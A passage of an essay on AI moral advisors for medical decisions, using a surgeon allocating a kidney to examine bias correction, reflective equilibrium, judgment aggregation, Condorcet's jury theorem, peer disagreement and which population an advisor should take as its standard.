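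Clarke and colleagues explain why facts might matter even to a retributivist. Someone who thinks the guilty deserve to die may have little interest in deterrence but should still care how often courts convict the innocent. In a small pilot study, the researchers gave a convenience sample an essay on wrongful convictions, which reported one exoneration from death row for every five to seven executions. Most participants became somewhat less supportive of the death penalty, and a few changed their minds dramatically. The pilot is weak evidence, but the argument also applies to the surgeon. If she cares about years of life, she needs survival forecasts. If she thinks patients who damaged their own kidneys should wait longer, she needs to know what caused each patient's disease, and survival forecasts alone would not correct her judgment.

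Someone still has to select the facts. The Amherst essays were all criticisms of the death penalty, so the study shows what people think after reading one side's case. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, object that earlier studies all assumed an objective set of facts about the death penalty. They instead tested the effect of biased information, and were as interested in opponents of the death penalty as in supporters.

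### Whether the corrections impose anything

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that the point of such corrections is to help people apply their own standards, without imposing external ones that they might reject. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. The surgeon's judgment depends on ignorance, confusion or bias.
2. The surgeon accepts that moral judgments should not depend on these things.
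3. So an advisor that corrects for them holds her to a standard she already accepts.

The second premise is plausible in general terms, since hardly anyone defends what they would call a bias. But people who agree that bias is bad may disagree about whether a particular influence is a bias, and the advisor has to correct particular influences. When Marshall used this method, for example, he expected informed retributivists to go on supporting the death penalty, and he discounted their support because he thought retribution alone could not justify it. That is a moral premise, and the retributivists would have rejected it however much they read.

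A consistent racist is the hardest case for the argument. A surgeon might sincerely believe that white patients should get priority, even though she knows the medical facts, is well rested, and would apply the rule to her own family. An advisor that takes its principles from the user would only help her apply the rule more efficiently.

One might hope that few racists are like this, because most rely on false beliefs or on double standards that they would drop if they noticed them. It is hard to know how often information leads people to do so. One influential study reported that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they learned that it falls disproportionately on African Americans. *Revisiting white backlash*, by Butler, Nyhan and colleagues, failed to find this effect in two studies, one of which included an exact replication and the other a nationally representative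 sample. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that facts make people less prejudiced.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg could reply that their standard requires impartiality as well as information, and that the vast majority of their survey respondents said race should not count. This surgeon disagrees with that majority. An advisor that predicts what she would choose without her racial preference applies other people's standard to her. If it uses her own idea of impartiality instead, her judgment counts as correct.

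Giubilini and Savulescu accept that some limits have to come from outside the user. They would build in "moral filters", basic constraints on the criteria a user may enter, and consult a panel of moral experts about them. Liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life on people who reject both, and they can justify doing so without first settling whether morality is objective. This seems right, but it changes the standard to the user's own values within limits that other people set. Giubilini and Savulescu's example is an advisor that never recommends killing or stealing, but that filter would not stop the racist surgeon, who needs one against discrimination. They also accept that a simple filter would give bad advice in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, and suggest telling users not to rely on the advisor in those cases.

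A similar difficulty affects surgeons with ordinary views, because someone has to decide which influences count as distortions. Misreading a chart clearly does, but emotion is harder to classify. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct for "excessive" emotion, which requires a view about how much is appropriate. Giubilini and Savulescu regard disgust as an unreliable guide but note that it might count as a reason in itself, as the bioethicist Leon Kass has argued. If the surgeon has watched patient A decline for six years, her sympathy might distort her choice, or it might reflect a better grasp of what dialysis does to people.

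One option is to let the person decide which influences on her judgment to correct. When calm, she could go through a list of possible influences and mark the ones she would disown, and the advisor would correct only for those. The correction would then be hers in a fairly strong sense, but if she has a bias even when calm, it may also affect which influences she marks. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge a version of this problem, since a user would assess the advice by the same criteria that produced it. They answer that the advice will sometimes surprise the user, who then has to reconsider the criteria. That helps only with biases whose results she would find surprising.

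### When the order of the facts matters

There may be no single answer to "what she would judge if informed", because the surgeon's judgment could depend on the order in which she learns the facts. Suppose she first reads that patient A's drinking contributed to the kidney failure, and later that A is raising three children alone. She may see the children as a mitigating detail in the file of someone who was careless. If she reads about the children first, she may see the drinking as a lapse in a hard life. She could end up choosing A in one case and B in the other, even though the facts are the same.

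When there are only two facts, an advisor can predict what she would judge after seeing them in both orders, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest. Ten facts can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, too many for anyone to read. An advisor with a good enough model of her could instead predict her choice for, say, 200 random orders. If she would choose B in 190 of them, order hardly matters and B is a reasonable candidate for her informed judgment. If she would choose B in 110, the advisor should report that her values don't settle the case. So the objection shows only that the standard sometimes gives no answer. Building such a model would take far more data from each person than the kidney studies collected.

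Information can also change what a person cares about. After a month on a dialysis ward, the surgeon might give waiting time much more weight than before. It isn't obvious whether the month has corrected her judgment or replaced her values. Asking her afterwards is of limited use because the month has already changed the person answering. A better test is to ask her beforehand whether she would trust her judgment more after such a month, since a yes would mean that her earlier self had authorized the change.

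### Letting the person do the correcting

Under both proposals, the advisor gives the user a verdict. The alternative is to help people revise their own views. The standard description of that process is *reflective equilibrium*, a method that the philosopher John Rawls developed. A person compares her principles with her considered judgments about cases and adjusts either or both until they fit. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium she does this within one moral outlook, while in *wide* reflective equilibrium she also weighs rival outlooks and the reasons for and against them.

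Giubilini and Savulescu think counterintuitive advice would prompt this process. In their example, an advisor with utilitarian criteria tells a user to give away most of her income. She might come to see a large donation as a duty, settle for giving a third of her income instead of a half, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. If the surgeon's principle about years of life favours patient B but she can't bring herself to pass over patient A, who has waited nine years, she can likewise add waiting time to the principle or change her mind about A.

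Coherence alone doesn't determine which she should do, and it may leave a bias in place. If her liking for talkative patients conflicts with her principles, she can remove the conflict by adopting a new principle, such as that a kidney should go to patients who communicate well because they are more likely to take their medication. Wide reflective equilibrium offers some protection, because she would have to consider other people's reasons for rejecting the new principle, including any evidence on whether quiet patients take their medication just as reliably. Even so, two surgeons who start from different judgments could end up with different views, and neither would have anything left to correct.

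*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2020) proposes an advisor that mainly asks questions. It would help users check their facts, clarify their concepts and find gaps in their reasoning, but leave the conclusion to them. Lara and Deckers worry that an advisor which applies the user's stated values leaves her little to do once she has entered them. A Socratic advisor might ask the surgeon whether she would still favour patient A if A's three children were adults. Being asked for reasons changed two people's minds in the interviews about kidney allocation, though their new views were not necessarily better. An advisor can also steer people by its choice of questions. And a conversation takes time, so the surgeon would need to have it well before the 3 a.m. call.

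Personalized language models could combine the two approaches. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, 2024) suggest training a model on a person's writing so that it can infer values the person finds hard to state and track how those values change. They are unsure whether this is feasible. Such a model would also learn any bias that runs through the person's writing, just as a model of the surgeon's choices learns hers.

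*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) presents and tests an advisor based on reflective equilibrium. In a process of up to 20 steps, a language model forms an intuitive judgment about a dilemma and checks it against ethical principles. If the judgment and the principles agree, the system goes almost straight to its final evaluation. If they conflict, it explores alternatives and scores the considerations for and against each candidate judgment. It adopts a candidate whose support exceeds its opposition by at least 30 points, and otherwise makes another round of adjustments.

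Kim and Ahn compared four versions: one model running the whole procedure, the same model with the procedure split among specialized agents, a version in which five companies' models contributed at five of the steps, and that third version with access to a library of principles and past cases. Each version went through 500 runs, with each of five models leading five runs on each of 20 dilemmas. The same five models then scored the advice from every version. The version with the library scored higher than the single model on consistency (by 0.12), justification (by 0.21) and alignment with ethical principles (by 0.13). It scored 0.47 lower on how well it carried out the steps, but that comparison was uneven because the scorers saw all the steps together for the single model and one at a time for the other versions. Averaged over the four measures, the difference was close to zero and not significant.

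The scores measure how language models rate one another's advice, and Kim and Ahn say the scores don't establish whether the advice is right or helps anyone. In an earlier study of the 20-step procedure, five human experts gave somewhat lower scores than the models did, 3.85 versus 4.25 out of 5. The system also doesn't correct people by their own values. The initial intuitive judgment comes from a language model and the principles come from the models or the library, so any equilibrium the system reaches is not the surgeon's. To make it hers, the system would have to start from her judgments and let her decide which to revise when a judgment conflicts with a principle.

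### Values that govern a public resource

The surgeon might pass all these tests and still be using the wrong values. A kidney from a deceased donor isn't hers, and the patients who don't get it have a stake in how she chooses. Suppose her considered view, informed and unhurried, is that artists should have priority. An advisor that holds her to her own values would then correct her whenever she forgot to favour artists.

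Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg partly recognise this. They observe that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and that a committee of experts often has different values from the local community. A single surgeon's values often differ from the community's too. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that users could share the advisor with people close to them, so that someone booking a restaurant takes a vegetarian partner's values into account. Extending this to the waiting list would bring in the patients' values, but only if the surgeon chose to include them.

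A better reply is that her own values may include a commitment to her role. Most surgeons presumably think they should follow their hospital's allocation policy even where they would have written it differently. If she gives the advisor that principle, the advisor will hold her to the policy, and her enthusiasm for artists will count as a bias by her own standard. This works for a conscientious surgeon, but a hospital would be unwise to let patients' protection depend on her conscience. It has reason to set the criteria itself and let her values guide only the choices that the criteria leave open.

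The objection is much weaker when a decision mainly affects the person making it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg discuss cancer patients who join early-phase drug trials, often with unrealistically high hopes of benefit. An advisor could give such a patient the actual odds and ask whether she still wants to take part. Some patients would join however low the odds, and others might withdraw. Since the decision is mainly about her own treatment, there is little reason to hold her to anyone else's view of how much the chance of benefit is worth.

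## When agreement with others corrects a bias

A surgeon who allocates a public resource has good reason to compare her judgment with other people's. If she picks patient A and nine of her ten colleagues would pick patient B, most people would tell her to think again. How much weight she should give her colleagues' judgment depends on what kinds of mistakes they make and whether they make them independently.

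### What averaging removes

Imagine that several surgeons each score patient A's claim to the kidney from 0 to 100. One surgeon's score is

score = correct score + b + e

Here b is the shared bias, the amount by which this group of surgeons is too high or too low on average. The term e covers whatever is peculiar to one surgeon, meaning her individual bias and her noise. It averages zero across the group, and its standard deviation is s. If the surgeons' values of e are independent of one another, the average of n scores is off by b plus the average of n values of e. That second part still has an expected value of zero, and its variance is s²/n, so

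expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

Averaging surgeons' judgments reduces the error from individual spread but not the error from shared bias. With a shared bias of 10 and an individual spread of 15, one surgeon's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is √(100 + 225), or about 18. For the average of a hundred surgeons, it is √(100 + 2.25), or about 10, and adding more surgeons cannot bring it below 10.

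The errors are often not independent. All the surgeons may have read the same chart summary, which happens to be wrong tonight. If the correlation between any two surgeons' values of e is ρ, then

expected squared error of the average = b² + ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/n

| Number of surgeons | Typical error, independent | Typical error, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
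| No limit | 10.0 | 12.0 |

When surgeons' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging the judgments of a hundred surgeons reduces individual error about as much as averaging those of five independent ones. Two kinds of shared error remain after averaging, and they differ in whether they persist across patients. Mistakes in chart summaries may mislead the surgeons in opposite directions from one case to the next, so their effects tend to cancel over many patients, but a shared liking for talkative patients affects the surgeons' judgment each time they see one.

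An advisor can estimate s from how much the surgeons' scores differ, but the scores contain no information about b. The surgeons may all score patient A within two points of one another and still be about ten points too high.

### Who gains from moving to the average

Suppose the advisor's reference standard is the average score given by a large group of surgeons, nearly all of whom like talkative patients. The correct score for one talkative patient is 60, but the group's average is 70.

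| Surgeon | Score | Reported gap | Actual error | Error after adopting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes talkative patients and is this patient's friend | 85 | +15 | +25 | +10 |
| Likes talkative patients | 70 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Has neither bias | 60 | −10 | 0 | +10 |

The first surgeon's colleagues are not the patient's friends, so the advisor is right to report that she has scored the patient too high. The reported gap of 15 is exactly the favour she does her friend. The third surgeon has the correct answer, but the advisor would persuade her to change it. In general, the reported gap is (b + e) − b = e, where b is the bias the group shares and e is the person's difference from the group. A group is therefore a good standard for finding a bias peculiar to one person, but it can't reveal a bias that person shares with the group.

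Deferring to the average still reduces error on the whole, at least for someone who knows nothing about how she differs from the group. If scores follow a bell curve with the numbers above, moving every surgeon to the average cuts their typical error from 18 to 10. But it moves about 41% of them further from the correct score, namely those who had scored the patient between 50 and 70. They make up about four in five of the surgeons below the average, while everyone above it moves closer to the correct score. The advisor would have to know the direction of the shared bias to know which side to leave alone.

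### Voting

At 3 a.m. the surgeon has to choose between two patients, so the natural aggregation rule is a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic theorem about such votes in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, exactly one of which is correct, and it assumes that

1. each voter has the same probability p of being correct,
2. p is above one half, and
3. whether one voter is correct is independent of whether the others are.

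If voters judge independently and each is right with probability p above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time when p = 0.6 and about 58% of the time when p = 0.51. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 voters and p = 0.4, it is right about 2% of the time.

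The third assumption fails more easily than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that votes aren't necessarily statistically independent just because no voter influenced another. A secret ballot prevents surgeons from copying one another, but they may have trained under the same people, read the same chart and used the same concepts, and any of these can lead them to make the same mistake.

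Assuming a single value of p also hides the damage that a shared bias does. Suppose that the correct scores of two patients, one talkative and one quiet, differ by five points, and that every surgeon's comparison favours the talkative patient by ten points and has noise with a standard deviation of 20. Each surgeon is right about 77% of the time when the talkative patient deserves the kidney, and about 40% of the time when the quiet one does. If the two kinds of case are equally common, a surgeon's overall accuracy is about 59%. Putting that figure into Condorcet's theorem gives a majority of 101 surgeons a 96% chance of being right. In fact, the majority is almost always right in the first kind of case and almost always wrong in the second, so it is right about 51% of the time, less often than a single surgeon chosen at random.

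Averaging scores leaves a shared bias unchanged, while voting can amplify its effect. If every surgeon favours the patient from the richer postal code in 62% of otherwise identical pairs, as the surgeon did in the swap test, a vote of 11 surgeons favours that patient about 80% of the time, and a vote of 101 does so more than 99% of the time. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports a similar effect among art professionals who guessed the price range of 90 artworks. The professionals presumably knew that expensive works are rare, and they leaned towards low prices. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it cost more than $30,000, while the majority of the panel had a 10% chance.

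### What could justify a value above one half

Outside evidence, such as later DNA tests, can sometimes show how often jurors are right. In the choice between two kidney patients, such evidence can check only the forecasts behind the choice, but some disputes that look moral are really about forecasts. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova, 2014) gives the example of two people who disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters crime. If the surgeon's colleagues choose patient B because they expect A's body to reject the kidney, accurate past forecasts are a reason to trust them on that point.

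One could also argue a priori that people's moral judgments are at least as accurate as chance. A person who was wrong more than half the time could improve by reversing every answer, and it would be strange if moral reflection were less accurate than a coin flip. This argument has some force for moral questions as a whole, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension that limits its use. People are plausibly right more often than not across a wide range of questions. But to make their votes independent, one has to hold their common influences fixed, which means looking at a narrow class of questions, such as choices in which the less deserving patient is the more charming. In some narrow classes, people are probably wrong more often than not. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the proportion of cases in which the common influences favor the correct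 answer (plus half of those in which they favor neither answer). Someone who consults an advisor about bias is asking about the cases in which these influences may favor the wrong answer.

Relativism makes it easier to defend the assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. A randomly chosen member of a community who carefully applies the standards most members hold has a better than even chance of being right by those standards. Jury theorems also don't require moral realism, according to the encyclopedia. They need a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and a constructivist can supply one if the construction happens before the vote. But under relativism, a lone critic of the community's basic standards is mistaken by definition, so an advisor built on relativism could never tell a community that those standards are wrong.

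### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have debated how much confidence to lose when one equally good judge disagrees, a smaller version of the same question. Kelly (2006) counts people as *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equals in general intellectual virtues, such as intelligence and honesty, and in exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a different test, under which the surgeon counts a colleague as a peer if she thinks that, if they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be mistaken.

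Elga argues that the surgeon should then give her colleague's judgment the same weight as her own. His example is two friends who watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement. After a hundred disagreements, that friend could conclude, without checking any of the results, that the other had made about seventy of the mistakes and so was the worse judge. This inference is absurd even if the first friend really is the better judge. Likewise, the surgeon can't learn that she is better than a colleague from a list of their disagreements.

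On Elga's equal weight view, a person's confidence that she is right in a disagreement should match how likely she would have thought this beforehand, given the circumstances, so she doesn't always have to split the difference. He imagines a friend who can't think straight in hot weather, whose opinion should count for less on a hot day. Similarly, a surgeon who considers herself her colleagues' equal at noon may well expect to be the one in error if she disagrees with them at 3 a.m., when she is groggy and they have slept and read the charts.

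In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that giving both verdicts equal weight ignores the evidence the two people were judging. Suppose someone who favours patient A disagrees with a colleague who has read the same charts, and the charts strongly favour A. Their opposing verdicts are further evidence to weigh alongside the charts. They should make her less confident in A, but they don't erase what the charts show. In Kelly's main example, a mathematician proves a conjecture, and one colleague after another examines the proof and independently declares it unsound. Although the proof is valid, the mathematician should lose confidence, because people can't simply see whether they have reasoned well. If only one colleague has objected, a genuine proof still counts for a great deal.

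How an advisor should present its results depends partly on whether Elga or Kelly is right. If Elga is, the advisor may only need to tell the surgeon how her colleagues voted and under what conditions, but if Kelly is, she also needs their reasons and the charts. Even on Kelly's view, though, verdicts outweigh everything else once enough peers have reached them independently, and a surgeon with five minutes to spare has little time to weigh the charts again. For her, the two views lead to nearly the same advice, which is to take independent disagreement seriously.

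That advice depends mainly on independence. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and uses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Most of those trained at Harvard, where the leading philosopher rejected the distinction, rejected it too. Agreement among fifty Oxford philosophers is therefore far weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who reached their views independently. Even if two colleagues haven't influenced each other, their agreement on a case is only one piece of evidence to someone who knows they will always respond in the same way.

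Whether colleagues judged independently can reverse the verdict. Assume that each surgeon is right with probability 0.6, whichever patient is the correct choice, and that there was no prior reason to favour either patient. Each independent vote then multiplies the odds on its patient by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Nine votes for B against two for A (the surgeon's own and one colleague's) give odds of 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, in favour of B. If all nine adopted the opinion of the head of the unit, their votes count as one, and the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of A. An advisor that reports "nine of ten colleagues disagree with you" without saying how they formed their views omits the most important fact.

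The size of the majority also matters. Vavova points out that if a hundred peers split evenly, each should move towards suspending judgment, while someone who finds that 70 agree with them and 30 disagree may reasonably stay more confident. A participant could learn little from being in the minority on the kidney pair that split the public almost evenly.

### Whether anyone can identify a moral peer

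This assumes that the surgeon can tell who her peers are. She could check track records in arithmetic, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that nobody has an independent way to identify moral experts. So, as the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains, we should treat anyone as a peer. Sherman, in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, takes her argument to mean that his own moral judgment is no more credible than anyone else's. If so, hardly anybody is entitled to much confidence on a controversial moral question. This is a claim about what people can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) discusses a separate argument, which it tentatively traces to Sextus Empiricus, that moral disagreement counts against moral realism.

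The philosopher David Christensen uses a principle that Vavova calls Independence to rule out the crude form of the reply that people who get moral questions wrong aren't peers. Under this principle, when the surgeon decides how far to trust a colleague who disagrees with her, she may not rely on the disputed belief or on her reasoning for it. Otherwise she could dismiss any number of experts who chose B by saying that they must be mistaken because A should get the kidney.

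Elga and Vavova both accept a restriction of this kind and think it leads to less doubt than McGrath expects. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions concerning souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. If she sets aside the related questions too, she has removed so much of her outlook that she has no settled view of Beth's reliability. Either way, she has no good reason to count Beth as a peer.

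For Vavova, disagreement gives a stronger reason to reconsider when the two people have more common ground. Someone who shares all of the surgeon's moral views except the one about dependents gives her a strong reason to reconsider that view. A homicidal sociopath who disagrees with her about everything gives her almost none, because they have no common ground from which she could judge the sociopath reliable. Vavova's rule is to revise a belief when one has good independent reason to think the other person is equally likely to be right. She rejects the more demanding rule of revising unless one has independent reason to think oneself *more* reliable. That rule would require the surgeon to doubt everything she believes if someone disagreed with her about everything, because she would have no independent reasons left.

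Vavova's rule is reasonable as a guide to confidence, but it is awkward for detecting bias. It gives most weight to people whose outlook resembles the surgeon's, who are also the most likely to share her biases. The colleagues who could expose a shared bias tend to be the ones she has least reason to count as peers. A surgeon who sincerely thinks that white patients should come first may also find that she has little moral common ground with her critics, and the rule then gives her no reason to listen to them. Elga answers a related complaint by saying that everyone should consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view still requires most people to defer more than they do. That is true, but it means that the surgeon's reason to reconsider has to come from her critics' arguments, because the mere fact that they disagree doesn't give her one.

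Sherman offers a more practical way to assess other judges. According to the Prindle Institute, he notes that we can identify people's possible biases on non-moral matters, and argues that we can do the same in moral cases. This fits well with the swap test. Suppose that a colleague's choices follow patients' postal codes, the surgeon's do not, and both agree that postal code shouldn't count. The surgeon then has a reason to discount the colleague's vote on two patients from different areas, and that reason doesn't depend on which patient should get the kidney. An advisor could run the same test on every surgeon whose judgments it pools, and leave out or adjust the votes of those who fail.

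### When nearly everyone agreed and was wrong

In many societies that practised slavery, most people with a say in public life accepted it. Nearly everyone now thinks they were wrong. An advisor that took its standard from those people would have reported an opponent of slavery as biased, and would have based that judgment on a very large sample.

The old majority and the present one contradict each other about slavery, so unless "correct" just means correct by a society's own standards, at least one large and confident majority was mistaken. The argument therefore doesn't depend on today's consensus, even though our confidence that slavery was wrong owes something to how many people now agree. Even McGrath makes some room for this. Sherman reports that, when pressed by the philosopher Nathan King, she admitted that people may not always have had to regard those who disagreed with them as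 equally credible, though she maintains that we do now. Sherman thinks that supporters of gender equality and marriage equality are already in a position to reject that claim on those two issues.

A better defence is that the old consensus wasn't a consensus, because it left out the judgments of the enslaved, who knew best what slavery was like and had no interest in excusing it. In the averaging formula, slave owners and the people who lived off their trade shared a bias that came from their interest. Enslaved people lacked that bias, so counting their judgments would have changed b, while adding more slave owners never could.

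This defence explains a good deal, but the majority can still be wrong when the victims are counted. If enslaved people were 30% of a population and all of them condemned slavery, while 80% of the rest accepted it, a vote would still go 56% to 44% in favour. Including enslaved people would at least shift an average rating of how wrong slavery is. People also sometimes accept norms that disadvantage them, as the women who campaigned against votes for women did. Some people affected by a decision, such as infants and those not yet born, can't take part in any survey.

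The surgeon's advisor should consider who agrees as well as how many. Suppose all ten colleagues think talkative patients make better candidates because they are more engaged in their own care. Their agreement would be more convincing if quiet patients on the waiting list, who stand to lose from this view, shared it. This leaves open which groups should be counted, since populations differ in their views about who should get a kidney.

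### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to tell when a majority may be wrong without an answer key. They ask each person what the answer is and how other people will answer, then select the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

Their standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and realise that most others don't. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't correct the majority's error here, because the two sides were about equally confident.

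To see why the method works, suppose that 60% of people would say yes in a world where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would in a world where it is. People who know these figures, but not which world they are in, will predict something between 60% and 90%. In our world 60% say yes, which is below the predictions and so indicates that Philadelphia is not the capital. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method selects the best answer that the available evidence supports. In their tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21% fewer errors than majority vote, and on state capitals alone it made 48% fewer. In the art studies it in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from a half to about a quarter, which offset the professionals' tendency to choose low prices.

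They suggest that the method could also settle questions with no checkable answer, such as artistic merit or legal disputes. However, they tested it only on factual questions, and extending it to ethics is difficult because the method assumes that more people give an answer if it is correct than if it is incorrect. If all the surgeons like talkative patients and none has noticed that this is a bias, they will vote the same way whether or not talkativeness matters. Their predictions of each other's votes will then be roughly accurate, and whichever answer is surprisingly popular will be so by chance.

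A minority can also be larger than people expect for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In a slave-owning society, the method could well have picked out the answer of slavery's opponents, because they probably knew they were outnumbered, while many other people may hardly have known there were any opponents. But suppose 8% of surgeons privately think white patients should have priority, and surgeons on average predict 3%, because hardly anyone says so aloud. The surprisingly popular answer is then that white patients should have priority. People hide opinions that others condemn, so on moral questions the method will tend to favour stigmatised views, whether or not they are right.

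It could still be useful where a moral disagreement depends on information. If most surgeons prefer talkative patients because they expect those patients to take their medication, and a few know from the clinic's records that quiet patients take theirs just as reliably, those few resemble the people who had heard of Harrisburg. An advisor could treat a surprisingly large minority as a reason to ask its members what they know, and then tell the surgeon what they said rather than how many of them there are.

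Experiments on moral judgment in groups also lack an answer key. Researchers can measure whether people agree more after a discussion, or change their minds less in the following week, but neither would show that the group had moved towards the right answer. A swap test would show more. Researchers could run the postal-code version with surgeons alone and then in groups of three, and compare how often they favour the richer area. Discussion might reduce the bias, because nobody can offer a respectable reason for preferring a postal code, or it might spread one persuasive member's preference to the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who deliberate draw on a wider range of sources but also become more alike in their judgments. An advisor that needs both independent judgments and the reasons raised in discussion should therefore collect each surgeon's judgment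 privately before the discussion begins.

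## Which population should count

Someone has to tell an advisor whose judgments to compare the surgeon's with, and that choice can determine whether it reports a bias. Suppose patient A rarely drank. Patient B had five drinks a day before the diagnosis, but would gain six more years of life from the kidney than A. The surgeon subtracts eight years from B's gain for that much drinking, so she chooses A. Three groups have said how many years they would subtract for the same drinking (the figures are invented).

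| Group | Average penalty, in years | Standard deviation | Surgeon's gap from the average | Choice implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the town | 7 | 3 | +1 (0.3 standard deviations) | A |
| Patients on the waiting list | 2 | 2 | +6 (3 standard deviations) | B |
| A temperance society | 12 | 4 | −4 (1 standard deviation) | A |

An advisor that reports any gap larger than two standard deviations would call the surgeon biased against drinkers if it compared her with the patients on the waiting list, but would report nothing if it compared her with the town. Her penalty is slightly smaller than the one the temperance society would choose. The spread within a group matters too. If the patients' views varied more, with a standard deviation of 6, her penalty would be only one standard deviation above their average and the advisor would report nothing.

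Most respondents in the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe thought alcohol abuse should affect who gets a kidney, even when it happened before the diagnosis, but counting it seems unfair to some people. The choice of population matters less for race, because the vast majority wanted to exclude it.

### Evidence and entitlement

So far, other people's agreement has mattered as evidence of what is right. But people may also have a right to a say, whether or not they are good judges, and this can favour a different group. If the advisor is meant to gather evidence, it should look for people who are informed, independent and free of the bias in question, even if they are few or atypical. Thirty nurses from different countries might provide better evidence than a million people who have never heard of dialysis. If the advisor is meant to respect people's right to a say, a taxpayer's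 view counts even if she knows little about kidneys, much as her vote does.

An advisor that treats a group's judgments as evidence should discount those of members who fail a swap test. But if the members have a right to a say, discounting their judgments is closer to taking away their vote. The advisor should also describe its findings differently in each case. Disagreement with good judges suggests that the surgeon is probably mistaken. Disagreement with people entitled to set the priorities shows that she is departing from those priorities, which may be a reason to change her choice even if her own view is better.

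Online communities are the cheapest group to consult and probably the least suitable. Their members choose to take part, so their views may be unusual, and they have no particular claim to decide who gets a kidney. A representative national sample has a better claim, at least where the public runs the hospitals, though most of its members will know little about transplants.

The patients on the waiting list know what dialysis is like and have the most at stake. But their interests conflict, because counting past drinking against patients would help those who never drank at the expense of those who drank heavily. Their average view could therefore depend on who happens to be on the list. One remedy is to ask people before they know whether they will need a kidney. Almost anyone might, so the affected group is then roughly the whole country.

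If paying for public hospitals gives people a right to a say, those who pay the most tax should have the largest say, and patients who are too ill to work should have the smallest. That is hard to accept when wealth isn't supposed to affect the decision. The argument is better if it treats public funding as evidence that the hospital is a public institution, which answers to all citizens equally. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also give a practical reason for including the public, which is that people may be less inclined to support a hospital that ignores their values. Public support matters for transplants because the kidneys come from the public too, but this reason would be just as strong if the public's values were wrong.

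Consulting all of humanity would help cancel out mistakes peculiar to one culture, but people on another continent have little claim to decide who gets a kidney in Alabama. A wider sample also might not give answers that its advocates like. In Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies suggests that a system trained on a representative sample of humanity might make more disturbing judgments than one trained on Americans, who are probably further to the left. But to call those judgments disturbing, he needs a standard other than what most of humanity thinks.

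### Kidney priorities from public choices

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues turned the public's choices into weights for a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay, to name four features that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not.

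| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

These numbers depend on the question as well as on the people. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Freedman and colleagues also point out that more participants might have accepted criminal record if asked about it directly.

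The researchers kept the top three features and asked another 289 people to choose between eight fictional patients, in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Participants chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem in 94% of the pairs that included that patient, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer in 6%.

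The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing a patient is that patient's score divided by the sum of both patients' scores. Among patients without cancer, the 30-year-old heavy drinker scored 0.103 and the 70-year-old light drinker 0.070. A random participant would therefore choose the younger patient about 60% of the time, so a surgeon who let drinking outweigh a 40-year age difference would be in a large minority.

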